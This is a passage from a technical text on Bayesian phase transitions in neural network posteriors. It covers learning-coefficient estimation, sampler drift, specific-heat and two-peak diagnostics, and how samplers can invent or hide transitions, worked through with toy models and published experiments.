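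A moderate penalty does not reliably keep the chain in its phase. In the toy model of superposition, changing a 5-gon into the nearest hexagon means lengthening and rotating its arrows, adding a sixth arrow and lowering the biases. The squared distance is about 3.1, so the penalty is about 1.5γ nats. With γ = 1, this is far less than the hexagon's 82-nat advantage in total loss at n = 4,000 and β = 1. If a chain stays near the 5-gon under these settings, it is because of the barrier.

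Lau and colleagues regard the step size ε as the most important setting. Large steps inflate the variance around the minimum and so raise λ̂, or make the chain diverge. Small steps may leave the chain too close to its starting point, which lowers λ̂. They suggest calculating the probability that an accept-reject test would have accepted each step, without rejecting any, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower average indicates that numerical errors are large and smaller steps are needed.

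When the learning coefficient is estimated at several sample sizes, the step size should fall as nβ rises. Between n = 1,000 and n = 100,000, nβ increases 60-fold at the usual temperature, so a step size that is accurate at the smallest n could be unstable at the largest. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* handles this by making the step size inversely proportional to nβ.

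The chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, and the loss then rises to its equilibrium level. Including samples from this rise in the average lowers the estimate, so Lau and colleagues discard samples until the loss trace is flat. They warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a large underestimate. In their tests on deep linear networks, they ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps and kept only the last 10%.

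Estimates made with different settings are hard to compare. Lakkapragada retuned the sampler for each experiment, with γ between 1 and 5, step sizes between 0.0005 and 0.003, and 400 to 2,000 steps. A direction with nβh = 1, for example, contributes 0.25 to λ̂ at γ = 1 but 0.08 at γ = 5.

### Global estimates

A global estimate drops the penalty and lets the chain move through the whole posterior. Its target is the learning coefficient of the whole model, which is the smallest λ among the parameters with the lowest loss. Two temperatures, β₁ < β₂, are enough to estimate it without a reference loss:

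λ̂ = (E_{β₁}[nL_n] − E_{β₂}[nL_n]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

Taking a difference between two temperatures adds Monte Carlo error. If both runs have the same ESS, the standard error is √5 ≈ 2.2 times that of the single-temperature estimate when β₂ is twice β₁, and 7.8 times when β₂ is only 1.2 times β₁. Widely spaced temperatures reduce this error but make it more likely that the dominant phase changes between them.

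In the polygon example at n = 4,000, a run at β = 0.1 should be almost entirely in the 5-gon phase and a run at β = 0.2 almost entirely in the hexagon phase. The formula then gives a λ̂ of about 21, although the two phases have learning coefficients of 7 and 8.5. A smooth loss with 18 parameters cannot have a learning coefficient above 9 at any minimum, so the error is at least detectable here.

The learning coefficient is also the slope of F_n − nL₀ against log n, where L₀ is the lowest loss. Drton and Plummer measured such slopes in their simulation with normal mixtures, described earlier. If each free energy has a standard error of 0.36 nats, the slope estimated from two sample sizes has a standard error of 0.73 when the sizes differ by a factor of two, and 0.22 when they differ by a factor of ten.

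A transition also distorts this slope. In the toy model, with the hexagon's loss as L₀, the slope is about 7 + 0.02055n while the 5-gon dominates, or about 15 at n = 400. It falls to 8.5 only after the hexagon becomes dominant.

### Curves over sample size

To draw a local curve, the analyst chooses a phase, finds its minimum on each dataset, and computes λ̂ from samples that stay in that phase. If the curve levels off, the free energy formula with a constant λ probably describes the phase fairly well over that range of sample sizes. If the curve keeps changing, the formula may need different values of λ at different sample sizes.

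The estimate λ̂ can change gradually even when there is only one minimum and one phase. For the loss w⁴ + 0.01w², the quartic term dominates far from zero, so the minimum looks degenerate, but the quadratic term dominates close to zero. With exact sampling and no penalty, λ̂ rises from 0.27 at nβ = 100 to 0.37 at nβ = 10,000 and 0.49 at nβ = 1,000,000.

A local curve does not show which phase the posterior occupies. The 5+-gon and the hexagon have the same λ, so accurate estimates from the two phases would agree. In the failed run at n = 4,000, even a perfect local estimate from the chains stuck in the 5+-gon would not have revealed the problem.

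Predicting a transition requires the loss and λ for each phase, as well as the constant term. Near the predicted crossing at n = 601, an error of 0.1 in Δλ changes the free-energy difference by 0.64 nats and moves the crossing by about 35 observations.

Chen and colleagues report estimates for the polygons from a tuned sampler with n = 5,000, γ = 0.1 and chains of 10,000 steps.

| Phase | Exact λ | Estimate | Standard deviation between chains |
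|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| 5+-gon | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are too high, and the one for the 5+-gon exceeds the maximum of 9. Much of the error cancels in the difference between the 5-gon and 6-gon estimates, which gives a Δλ of 1.3 instead of 1.5. That would put the crossing near 540 observations rather than 601. Chen and colleagues ran ten chains per polygon and discarded unhealthy ones. Even if they kept all ten, the standard error of Δλ would be about 0.33, equivalent to a shift of about 115 observations in the crossing.

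Many published curves plot λ̂ against training steps, not sample size. The dataset stays the same, and w* moves as the optimiser updates the network. Chen and colleagues trained the toy model on a fixed set of 1,000 examples and found that λ̂ rose when the loss dropped. Lau and colleagues tracked λ̂ while training an image classifier and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower values. A step in either curve means that training has reached a region with different geometry. It does not locate a critical sample size, because the posterior was the same at every training step.

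### When samples leave the phase

Suppose a chain starts at the minimum of phase A, but its samples come from phase B. The reference loss is then from the wrong phase, and the estimate becomes

λ̂ = λ_B + nβ(L_B − L_A).

With the 5-gon as A and the 6-gon as B, the result at n = 601 and β = 1 is 8.5 − 601 × 0.02055, or about −3.9. A true learning coefficient cannot be negative, so an analyst would notice the error. The next table gives the readings for drift in both directions at n = 601, ignoring the penalty.

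| Starting phase | Phase sampled | λ̂ at β = 1 | λ̂ at β = 1/log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 5-gon | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 5-gon | 6-gon | −3.9 | 6.6 |
| 6-gon | 6-gon | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 5-gon | 19.4 | 8.9 |

At the usual temperature, the drifted chains give almost the same values as the healthy ones. The same agreement can occur in models other than the polygons. If we ignore the constant, the critical sample size satisfies n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL. Substituting this into the formula above gives exactly λ_A for a chain that has drifted to B. So near a transition, the standard estimator is least able to detect that the chain has changed phase.

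Even at β = 1, the drifted estimate would be positive in nearly one dataset in five, because the total loss gap has a standard deviation of 4.2 nats across datasets. Partial drift is also hard to see. If 30% of the samples come from the 6-gon, the estimate averages 3.7, which looks like an accurate value for a simpler phase.

Chen and colleagues discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point where it started. This check works well at their sample size of 5,000, because about 88% of samples from the 6-gon should have a lower loss than the 5-gon. At n = 601 and β = 1/log n, fewer than one in a thousand would, because the chain's high temperature keeps its loss far above the 6-gon's minimum. Labelling the samples by their corners and biases is a more direct check, although the labels become less reliable at high temperature.

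Drift also explains the negative estimates that Chen and colleagues reported along training runs. They used a step size of 0.001 throughout these runs because they could not predict which critical points a run would visit. This was too large for the very degenerate 4-gons, so chains that started there drifted into phases with lower loss. The estimates were still ordered correctly, with higher values at less degenerate points. For the tuned estimates, they lowered the step size to 0.00005 for the 5-gon and 6-gon phases and to 0.0000005 for the most degenerate 4-gons.

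Very small steps create the opposite problem. At n = 5,000 and β = 1/log n, the variance along a direction with curvature 0.1 takes about 340 steps to come within about a third of its equilibrium value when ε = 0.00005. When ε = 0.0000005, it takes about 34,000 steps, more than three times the length of their chains. If the degenerate 4-gons have directions this shallow, the tuned estimates for them are probably too low.

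Lau and colleagues mention that estimates can also be negative if w* is not near a local minimum, as can happen partway through training, because the chain can then find lower losses close to its starting point. Smaller steps or a shorter chain may remove the negative value, but the chain may then explore too little of the neighbourhood.

### A transition that appears too late

A global run at β = 1/log n behaves roughly like a posterior for n/log n observations. If the posterior changes phase at 601 observations, the tempered run changes phase when n/log n reaches 601, at about n = 5,100. The table uses the free energy formula to track the 5-gon and 6-gon through this delay. The last column is a global λ̂ with the 6-gon's loss as the reference.

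| Sample size | n/log n | 6-gon share at β = 1 | 6-gon share at β = 1/log n | Global λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 601 | 94 | 50% | 0.05% | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 99.9% | 0.07% | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | 263 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 12.4 |
| 4,000 | 482 | over 99.9% | 11% | 16.0 |
| 5,134 | 601 | over 99.9% | 50% | 13.9 |
| 8,000 | 890 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 8.6 |

Counting phases in the tempered run at n = 4,000 would give the 5-gon 89% of the posterior, when it holds almost none. The λ̂ curve is just as misleading, because it rises to about 16 and then drops to 8.6, although the posterior has been in a phase with λ = 8.5 since shortly after n = 601.

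The exact length of the delay is uncertain. As estimated earlier, the smaller random variation in a tempered dataset could bring the crossing forward to an nβ of about 450, so the run would change phase near n = 3,700. The table also leaves out the 4-gons, which probably matter when n/log n is below 400. Neither correction removes the delay, so occupancies have to be estimated from samples at β = 1.

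The delay does not affect a local estimate if the chain stays in its phase, because the estimate then does not depend on which phase dominates. The delay can also help, since a chain started in the 5-gon is less likely to drift to the 6-gon at this temperature.

### Tests on networks with known learning coefficients

Deep linear networks can be used to check samplers on large models, because theorems give their learning coefficients exactly. These networks multiply an input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates agreed well with the theory in networks of up to 100 million parameters. However, they compared each estimate with the smallest λ among all optimal parameters, which is only a lower bound on the learning coefficient at the parameter they had sampled around.

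Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark that uses the exact λ at two kinds of chosen parameter. Special parameters have the smallest λ of any optimal parameter, and a formula gives this λ in networks of 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Generic parameters are less degenerate, but finding their exact λ means solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limits these tests to networks of about 10,000 parameters.

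They tested five stochastic-gradient samplers over a range of step sizes, running one chain per network. The samplers were standard SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size for each weight (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that add momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). They measured the relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ, how much it varied, and how often the estimates ranked two networks correctly.

Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but with standard SGLD a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less and preserved the order of the true values more often. Both scale the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients, so steep directions get smaller steps.

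Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD mainly because its failures are easy to see. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump far above d/2 and its loss trace shows large spikes. AdamSGLD's estimates worsen gradually, and its loss trace may look normal. In a small language model whose true λ is unknown, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, while standard SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no sign of a problem.

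SGLD underestimated the learning coefficient at special parameters but was accurate at generic ones, while RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD overestimated it at generic parameters. Such errors do not cancel in the difference Δλ between two phases that differ in degeneracy. If a sampler were exact for the 6-gon but 10% too low for the more degenerate 5-gon, the estimated Δλ would be 2.2 instead of 1.5, and the predicted crossing would move from 601 to about 860 observations.

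The benchmark covers only one family of models, as Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge. It also tests sampling around a single point, so a sampler could get a perfect score without ever moving between phases.

### Estimates in a billion-parameter model

For a large language model, there is no exact λ to compare with, and it is unclear how far the samples should move. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied this in Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public training checkpoints. They varied one attention head or multilayer perceptron (MLP) block at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed on a bracket-matching task.

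Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the predictions. With a penalty strong enough to prevent this, the samples depended almost entirely on the penalty rather than the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore drew random displacements directly and counted only those in an explicit region where predictions, loss and accuracy stayed nearly the same. With a typical displacement of 2.5% of a weight's size, all draws were in the region for 99.96% of the component and checkpoint pairs. At 20%, this was true for only 52% of pairs.

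They then reweighted the draws to represent different temperatures. They required, for both the actual loss and its quadratic approximation, an effective sample size of at least 100 out of 128 pairs of draws, and they checked that the weights were not dominated by a few draws. Only 55% of the combinations of component, checkpoint, displacement size and temperature passed. In those combinations, the reweighted distribution was still close to that of the original random displacements, and the estimate was almost proportional to nβ. It measured the average curvature of the loss and had not begun to approach a learning coefficient.

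To reach larger values of nβ, Ji and colleagues calculated the quadratic part of the estimate directly from the curvatures, summing each direction's contribution under the penalty formula given earlier. Over two successive tenfold increases in nβ at fixed penalty, the median estimate rose by factors of 3.9 and 4.0. It kept rising because the curvatures formed a continuous range. If a component had clearly separate constrained and free directions, the total would level off once nβ was large enough to include all the constrained ones.

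For such a component, λ̂ would keep rising with n whether or not the posterior ever changed phase. The corrections beyond the quadratic part were too small to change this. At one of the larger values of nβ that they sampled directly, the median correction was 0.03% of the estimate.

The estimates may still be useful for comparing components at fixed settings. At the final checkpoint, estimates from a separate Metropolis sampler for the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing each component. On brackets in ordinary text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

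## Fluctuation peaks and two-peaked loss distributions

An analyst has to know about a phase before estimating its occupancy, free energy or local learning coefficient, but the loss can reveal coexisting phases that the analyst has not yet identified. If a chain moves between phases with different typical losses, the total loss varies more than it does inside either phase, and its histogram may have two peaks.

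### The covariance identity

As before, U = nL_n is the total loss. The average of any quantity f over the tempered posterior is a ratio of two integrals,

E_β[f] = ∫ f exp(−βU) φ dw / ∫ exp(−βU) φ dw.

Differentiating with respect to β brings down a factor of −U in each integral, and the quotient rule gives

dE_β[f]/dβ = −E_β[fU] + E_β[f] E_β[U] = Cov_β(f, −U).

The average of a quantity f changes with β at a rate equal to the covariance of f with the log-likelihood −U, so samples from one temperature are enough to estimate the rate. If f is the indicator of phase B, which has occupancy p, the rate is p(1 − p) times the amount by which A's mean total loss exceeds B's.

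Choosing f = U gives minus the variance of the total loss. Multiplying this variance by β² gives the specific heat,

C(β) = β² Var_β(U).

In physics, this is the rate at which average energy rises with temperature, 1/β. Within one phase, as shown earlier, it stays close to λ once β is well above 1/n. Some authors leave out the factor β². Plummer, for example, uses "heat capacity" to mean the variance alone, which falls a hundredfold between β = 0.1 and β = 1 within a single phase. A peak is easier to see on the curve that includes β², which is nearly flat without a transition.

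The susceptibility of an order parameter f is its variance multiplied by β,

χ_f(β) = β Var_β(f).

Plummer derives a limit on how fast the average of an order parameter f can change with temperature. The absolute slope is at most the standard deviation of f times that of U. A rapid change therefore requires large fluctuations in at least one of f and U, but both can fluctuate strongly without a rapid change if their covariance is near zero.

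### The variance at a crossing

Suppose phase B has occupancy p, and let U_A, U_B and V_A, V_B be the means and variances of the total loss within the two phases. The overall mean lies at a distance p|U_A − U_B| from U_A and (1 − p)|U_A − U_B| from U_B. Averaging the squared distances with weights 1 − p and p gives p(1 − p)(U_A − U_B)², so

Var(U) = (1 − p)V_A + pV_B + p(1 − p)(U_A − U_B)².

According to the free energy formula, the 5-gon and 6-gon phases in the toy model of superposition have equal occupancy at 601 observations. If we ignore random variation between datasets, the mean total loss at that point is 601 × 0.06874 + 7 = 48.3 nats in the 5-gon phase and 601 × 0.04819 + 8.5 = 37.5 nats in the 6-gon phase. The gap is 10.85 nats. Because occupancy is equal, the variance between the phases is a quarter of the squared gap, or 29.4. Adding the average variance within the phases, 7.75,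 gives a specific heat of about 37 at β = 1.

| Sample size | 6-gon share | Specific heat |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3% | 8.3 |
| 500 | 14% | 16.6 |
| 601 | 50% | 37.2 |
| 700 | 86% | 28.4 |
| 800 | 97% | 13.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 8.7 |

The curve peaks at about 624 observations, slightly after the crossing, because the loss gap keeps growing with n.

Random variation in the data moves the peak but hardly changes its height. At a crossing, the loss advantage of the complex phase equals its complexity cost, so the gap between the mean losses is Δλ log n + Δc − Δλ. If a dataset's crossing falls at 450 observations instead of 601, the specific heat there is 35, and if it falls at 750, the specific heat is 39. Averaging the curves of many datasets therefore gives a lower and wider peak than any single dataset's.

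Some transitions produce almost no peak. If two phases have the same lowest loss, their mean losses at β = 1 differ only by Δλ. With Δλ = 1.5, coexistence adds at most 0.56 to the specific heat. A suitable order parameter can reveal such a transition. For instance, if the effective number of active units is near 4 in one phase and near 5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each, the variance of this number rises from 0.04 to 0.29 at equal occupancy.

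### How much data it takes to resolve two signals

In 2015, Tokuda, Nagata and Okada, in *Estimating a minimum required sample size for Bayesian learning*, used a "Bayesian specific heat" to find how much data a model needs before it can recover hidden structure. They studied radial basis function networks, which add up bell-shaped curves:

g(x; w) = Σ a_k exp(−b_k (x − μ_k)²/2).

The true function had two such units. They generated 100 datasets of n = 101 points each, with a noise precision (inverse variance) γ of a million, and sampled the posterior by exchange Monte Carlo. They kept n fixed, varied β, and plotted the results against the effective amount of data, nβγ.

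For the two-unit model, the specific heat changed sharply twice, with plateaus before, between and after the changes. On the first plateau, the data barely constrained the parameters. On the second, the posterior fitted the data with effectively one unit, and on the third it resolved both. The free energies of the one-unit and two-unit models crossed near the second change, at nβγ of about 10,000. Tokuda and colleagues took this value as the minimum effective amount of data for identifying two units. For 101 points at β = 1, it corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

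This conversion assumes that tempering very clean data has the same effect as adding noise. The noise in the datasets had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the experiment shows where the change typically occurs but reveals little about how much that location would vary between noisy datasets.

*Emergent limits of an indirect measurement from phase transitions of inference* (2020) extends this work. A later version is titled *Intrinsic regularization effect in Bayesian nonlinear regression scaled by observed data*. *Physical Review Research* published the work in December 2022, according to Kyushu University's press release *計測データの量や質に対するベイズ推定のスケーリング則を解明* (2022). Both versions use parallel tempering at 400 noise levels, with 100,000 sweeps after burn-in, and calculate free energies by bridge sampling, which estimates the ratio of two distributions' total masses.

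One of their examples has two signals of equal height whose centres are 0.5 apart, or about 1.6 times the width of each signal, so their sum looks almost like a single signal. As the noise decreases, the model with the lowest free energy changes from no signal to one signal and then to two. The two-signal model's specific heat peaks near both changes. It is about 1.5 between the peaks and 3 after the second. The 3 is half the number of parameters in the model, which has six, as expected when the posterior is close to normal. Between the peaks, the posterior lies near parameters that reproduce one signal, for example by giving both components the same position and width.

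The peaks and the free-energy crossings do not always match. When the true signals are about 2 or more apart, the two-signal model's peaks merge into one. Tokuda and colleagues still find a range of noise levels where the one-signal model has the lowest free energy, but its parameters are poorly determined in that range.

They also derive how the specific heat varies between datasets. If β is at most of order 1/log n relative to the true noise level, the specific heat approaches a typical curve as n grows. At the true noise level, the difference between a dataset's specific heat and the typical curve may not shrink with n. A peak in one dataset at β = 1 is therefore weaker evidence than a peak of the same size that recurs in many datasets.

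### Peaks without coexistence

In both Tokuda studies, the specific heat of the one-signal model also has a peak or jump, even though that model is regular once the signal is detectable. The 2015 paper attributes this to the prior, which the posterior follows when the data are too noisy; at lower noise, the posterior gathers around the true parameter. A poster abstract from later that year, *Minimum required data amount in Bayesian inference*, calls such changes "crossovers or phase transitions".

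A crossover can produce a large peak even if the posterior never splits. Take a model with two parameters, a standard normal prior, and a loss of half the squared distance from a point 5 units from the origin. The posterior is a single normal bump at every temperature, and the specific heat is exactly

(κ/(1 + κ))² + 25κ²/(1 + κ)³, where κ = nβ.

This rises from zero to about 4.2 near κ = 2.2 and then falls to 1, the model's learning coefficient. The peak occurs as the bump moves from the centre of the prior towards the minimum of the loss, because a small shift in the bump changes the loss a lot while the minimum is still far away.

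Susceptibility can peak for an even simpler reason. Its factor of β makes it zero at β = 0, and it falls again if the variance of f later falls faster than 1/β. In the earlier invented phase with 17 parameters, if f is the excess loss per observation, the susceptibility is 8.5β/(1 + nβ)². This peaks at nβ = 1, even though the posterior is again a single normal bump at every temperature.

A histogram can separate these cases. In both normal examples, the loss distribution has one peak at every temperature.

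### Plummer's tempering experiments

Plummer reports susceptibility peaks for the order parameters described earlier: |μ| in a normal mixture, the second singular value in reduced-rank regression, and N_eff in a network with ten hidden units that learns to imitate another network. The sampling used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a logarithmic grid of β covering several orders of magnitude.

As β rose, the second singular value fell towards zero and N_eff decreased. Plummer interprets the peak in the network's susceptibility, β Var(N_eff), as the point where configurations with different numbers of active units coexist. Coexistence could produce this peak, but so could the steady narrowing of a single-peaked distribution. Histograms of N_eff at the peak would help distinguish these explanations, but Plummer plots only averages and fluctuations. The paper also gives no dataset sizes or chain lengths,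 so we can't judge how well the chains mixed.

Plummer attributes the mixture's peak to fluctuations between symmetric configurations. But switching between μ and −μ doesn't change |μ|, so it can't contribute to the variance of |μ|.

A companion paper, *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2026), gives more detail about its samplers. Plummer fitted a two-component mixture to 200 observations from normal distributions centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The component means and the mixing proportion were unknown. For each of seven values of β from 0.25 to 2, four NUTS chains each ran 2,000 warm-up iterations and kept 2,000 samples.

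The reduced-rank regression had eight predictors, six responses and a coefficient matrix of rank 2. It also used 200 observations and four NUTS chains, but each chain had 1,000 warm-up iterations and 1,000 samples. In both models, the estimated fluctuation decreased smoothly as β rose, with no peak. The variances of the mixture's component shares and of the regression's effective rank also decreased.

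Plummer concludes that the mixture's posterior changes continuously over this range, which is roughly equivalent to 50 to 400 observations. The experiment therefore can't exclude a transition at smaller sample sizes.

The definition of the fluctuation also has a problem. Plummer sums the variances of the individual observations' log-likelihoods and treats the result as the variance of the total log-likelihood, but this omits the covariances between the terms. For example, when we estimate the mean of a normal distribution with known variance under a flat prior, the total log-likelihood has a posterior variance of exactly 1/2, but the individual variances add up to about 1.

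The distinction matters most near a transition. When the posterior at 601 observations is split equally between the 6-gon and a particular 5-gon, coexistence adds about 29 to the variance of the total loss but only about 4 to the sum of the individual variances. An analyst looking for a transition should therefore sum the losses over all observations for each posterior sample, then take the variance across samples.

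### The two-peak test

In 1991, Jooyoung Lee and J. M. Kosterlitz proposed a test for first-order transitions based on the distribution of the energy, which corresponds to the total loss here. At such a transition, the energy histogram has two peaks, one for each phase, separated by a valley. The valley's depth in nats is the logarithm of the ratio of the lower peak's height to the valley's height. If the valley deepens as the system grows, the transition is first-order.

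In *First-Order Phase Transitions*, Janke explains why the valley deepens as a lattice model grows. States with intermediate energy contain regions of both phases, and the boundary between the regions adds energy in proportion to its area. A larger lattice needs a larger boundary, so these states become exponentially rarer. Janke also derives the effect on the specific heat from the two-phase formula above. The energy gap between the phases is proportional to the number of sites V, so the peak in specific heat per site grows like V and its width in β shrinks like 1/V.

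For the 5-gon and 6-gon at n = 601, the histogram predicted from the gamma distributions of the excess loss has two peaks. The lowest point between them is about a fifth as high as the lower peak, which makes the valley 1.6 nats deep. At n = 1,000, the 5-gon's share is 0.06%, and its peak is little more than a shoulder on the 6-gon's. So the histogram has two clear peaks only near the crossing.

For a statistical model, enlarging the system means enlarging the model itself, for example by adding dimensions. Raising n instead moves the model away from the crossing. Lowering β to compensate keeps nβ at its critical value, but the distribution of βU then stays about the same, so the valley between the peaks doesn't deepen.

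The spike-and-slab target from the discussion of tempering has this property. Its two phases lie at different distances from the origin, and in high dimensions the density between them falls by about 0.8 nats per dimension. The valley is therefore about 40 nats deep at D = 50 and 400 at D = 500, apart from smaller corrections. Yallup plotted the loss distribution of this target and found the same two peaks, with a barrier that grows with dimension.

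Growth over a small range of sizes is not conclusive. In *Numerical Study of Finite Size Scaling for First Order Phase Transitions*, Billoire (1992) simulated Potts models with 10 and 20 states and found the expected dependence on size only on extremely large lattices. Billoire concluded that this kind of scaling cannot establish that a transition is first-order.

An ordinary chain can't measure a deep valley directly. If the valley is 40 nats deep, even a billion samples would almost certainly include none from the bottom. Yallup could plot the valley because Quenched Ensemble Sampling estimates the prior volume below each loss level instead of counting how often a chain visits that level.

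### A scan of five classification networks

Yallup used the same method to look for transitions in small Bayesian neural networks. Each network had two hidden layers of 16 tanh units and independent standard normal priors on its parameters. The five datasets covered sonar signals, types of glass, heart disease, credit approval and red wine, and each had 208 to 1,599 examples. The networks had 528 to 1,280 parameters, depending on the number of inputs and classes.

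Yallup lowered the stopping threshold, as in the spike-and-slab tests. None of the five loss distributions showed evidence of two phases. This is evidence against a large first-order transition at these dataset sizes, since the same procedure showed clear double peaks in spike-and-slab targets of comparable dimension.

Smaller transitions could go unnoticed. The method adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.7 nats to each total loss, which blurs features narrower than a few nats. In the polygon example at n = 601, this would reduce the valley from 1.6 to 0.9 nats. Yallup's plots also divide the loss by the number of training examples, so a gap of 11 nats in a dataset of 1,000 examples would span only 0.011 on the horizontal axis.

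The scan covers a single training set per task, at β = 1. If a transition happened at a much smaller sample size, the earlier phase would probably have too little mass left to see. Replacing the weight exp(−E) at each loss level E with exp(−βE) would give the distribution at other temperatures from the same estimated volumes. A scan over β would show whether two peaks appear anywhere between the prior and the posterior.

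An analyst cannot use the loss alone to distinguish phases with nearly equal losses, at any temperature. For example, two networks can use their hidden units differently and still have almost the same loss distribution. Distinguishing them requires an order parameter as well as the loss.

### Fluctuations from chains that rarely switch

All these signatures depend on samples that represent the posterior. The next table gives the specific heat an analyst would compute at β = 1 from long chains in the polygon example, again without variation between datasets. The chains that switch start in the 5-gon.

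| Behaviour of the chain | n = 601 | n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixes fully | 37 | 8.5 |
| Stays in the 5-gon | 7 | 7 |
| Stays in the 6-gon | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Switches once, after a tenth of the run | 19 | 594 |
| Switches once, halfway through | 37 | 1,636 |

A chain that never leaves its phase shows no peak, even at the crossing, and its specific heat agrees with the learning coefficient of that phase. A chain that switches once can have a very large specific heat, which depends mainly on when it switched. At n = 4,000, the single switch is a late escape from a metastable phase, and it creates a very large peak far from the real transition. This peak is larger than the one at n = 601 because the loss gap is larger.

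Pooling chains that are stuck in different phases has the same effect. As in the frozen limit, the result depends on where the chains started. If the share of chains in each phase stays constant, the computed specific heat keeps growing roughly as n², whereas the true value falls again after the crossing.

With repeated switches, the estimate is most reliable at the top of the peak, where p(1 − p) changes little with p. After 20 switches at equal occupancy, the estimated coexistence term is on average about 5% too low. At odds of ten to one, its standard error is about 37%, so the sides of the peak need longer runs than the top.

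The covariance identity also provides a check across temperatures. The slope of the average loss in β is minus the variance of the loss, so the drop in average loss between two inverse temperatures must equal the area under the variance curve between them. Suppose that, at n = 4,000, the chain at β = 0.12 samples only the 5-gon and the chain at β = 0.18 samples only the 6-gon. The average total loss drops by 93 nats, but the trapezoid rule applied to the two variances gives only 22. Either the chains have failed to switch or the variance has a peak between the two temperatures, and runs at more temperatures in that interval can help tell which. If the chains stay in the same phase at every temperature, the drop matches the area, so the check can't detect a failure to switch.

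## Telling a real transition from a sampling artifact

A curve of estimated occupancy against sample size can change because the posterior has changed phase, or because the sampler behaves differently at different sample sizes. A sampler can also miss a real transition, leaving the curve flat. No single diagnostic separates these cases, but the errors change in different ways when the analyst varies the starting points, run length or sampler.

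### How a sampler can invent, shift or hide a transition

Frozen chains stay near their starting points, so the curve shows how the starting distribution varies with the sample size n. In the toy model of superposition, the failed run at n = 4,000 largely reproduced its starting distribution.

A chain that still moves, but slowly, can make a transition appear at the wrong sample size. Suppose the analyst saves computation by starting each run from the last state of the run at the previous sample size. The chain then stays in the old phase past the critical sample size and switches late. It may never switch, because the time to escape over a fixed loss barrier grows exponentially with n. In many physical systems, by contrast, moving the control parameter far enough past the boundary removes the barrier.

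The effective temperature can also change with n. In the earlier minibatch example, gradient noise made a chain at n = 10,000 behave as though it had about 2,900 observations. With step size ε, minibatches of k examples and a gradient standard deviation of σ, the general formula for isotropic noise is

n_eff = n / (1 + εσ²n²/(4k)).

If ε and k stay fixed as n grows, n_eff rises to a maximum and then falls. In that example (ε = 0.00001, k = 100, σ = 1), the maximum is 3,162, at n = 6,325. If the true posterior changes phase at 3,000 observations, the samples would show the change near n = 4,560 and then show it reversing near n = 8,770. They would never show a change that truly occurs at 5,000, because n_eff never gets that high. Making ε proportional to 1/n only makes n_eff level off. For n_eff to keep growing in proportion to n, the ratio ε/k has to fall like 1/n².

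A fixed step size can also make a phase disappear from the samples as n grows. In the earlier example with ε = 0.0001, this happens to the phase with curvature 100 once n passes 400.

The size of a localising penalty does not depend on n. In the toy model, a penalty of strength γ = 10 around a 5-gon is about 15 nats at the nearest hexagon. Adding this penalty to the usual prior moves the predicted crossing from 601 to roughly 1,400 observations, ignoring the penalty's effect on the volume of each phase.

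Burn-in can end while the chain is still on a plateau, where the loss looks steady but the chain has not yet reached the dominant phase. Suppose the plateau lasts exp(0.01n) steps, where n is the number of data points, and the analyst discards the first 5,000 steps. Below about n = 850, most of the retained samples come from after the plateau. Above that, a growing share comes from the plateau, so the phase the chain visits first seems to become dominant as n increases.

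The share of samples labelled as each phase can change as the posterior narrows, even when the phases' occupancies stay fixed. Suppose phase A holds 60% of the mass and phase B holds 40% at every n. The order parameter has a standard deviation of 3/√n in A and 1/√n in B. The rule assigns a sample to a phase only if its order parameter is within 0.1 of that phase's typical value, and labels the rest "other". At n = 100, the rule labels 16% of the samples A and 27% B. At n = 10,000, it labels 60% A and 40% B. The two shares cross near n = 830, which could be mistaken for a transition. The shrinking "other" class is the warning sign, falling from 57% of samples to almost none.

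### A dominant phase that random starts rarely reach

Whether a sampler has missed the dominant phase is easier to check in a model where theory predicts which phase dominates. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) studied such a model in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*. A "teacher" network with one hidden layer and random weights generates noisy labels for Gaussian inputs. A "student" network with the same architecture has a posterior over its hidden-layer weights, given the data, the correct prior and the correct noise level. As the input dimension d grows, the number of hidden units stays at d/2 and the sample size n grows in proportion to d².

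The theory predicts two competing phases. In the universal phase, the student learns a quadratic combination of the teacher's weights, but its individual hidden units do not align with the teacher's. In the specialised phase they do align, and the student predicts much more accurately. The theory relies on the replica method, a heuristic calculation from statistical physics, and Barbier and colleagues describe its formulas as approximate. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues later conjectured in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) that the formulas are exact for one hidden layer if the activation function has no quadratic component. The conjecture covers tanh but leaves the question open for ReLU.

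The table shows two of the tests in the first paper, for teachers whose output weights are all equal. Excess error is the squared prediction error beyond the label noise. The overlap measures how closely the student's and teacher's quadratic combinations agree.

| | Adam, ReLU | HMC, polynomial activation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Predicted transition, n/d² | 0.22 | 0.26 |
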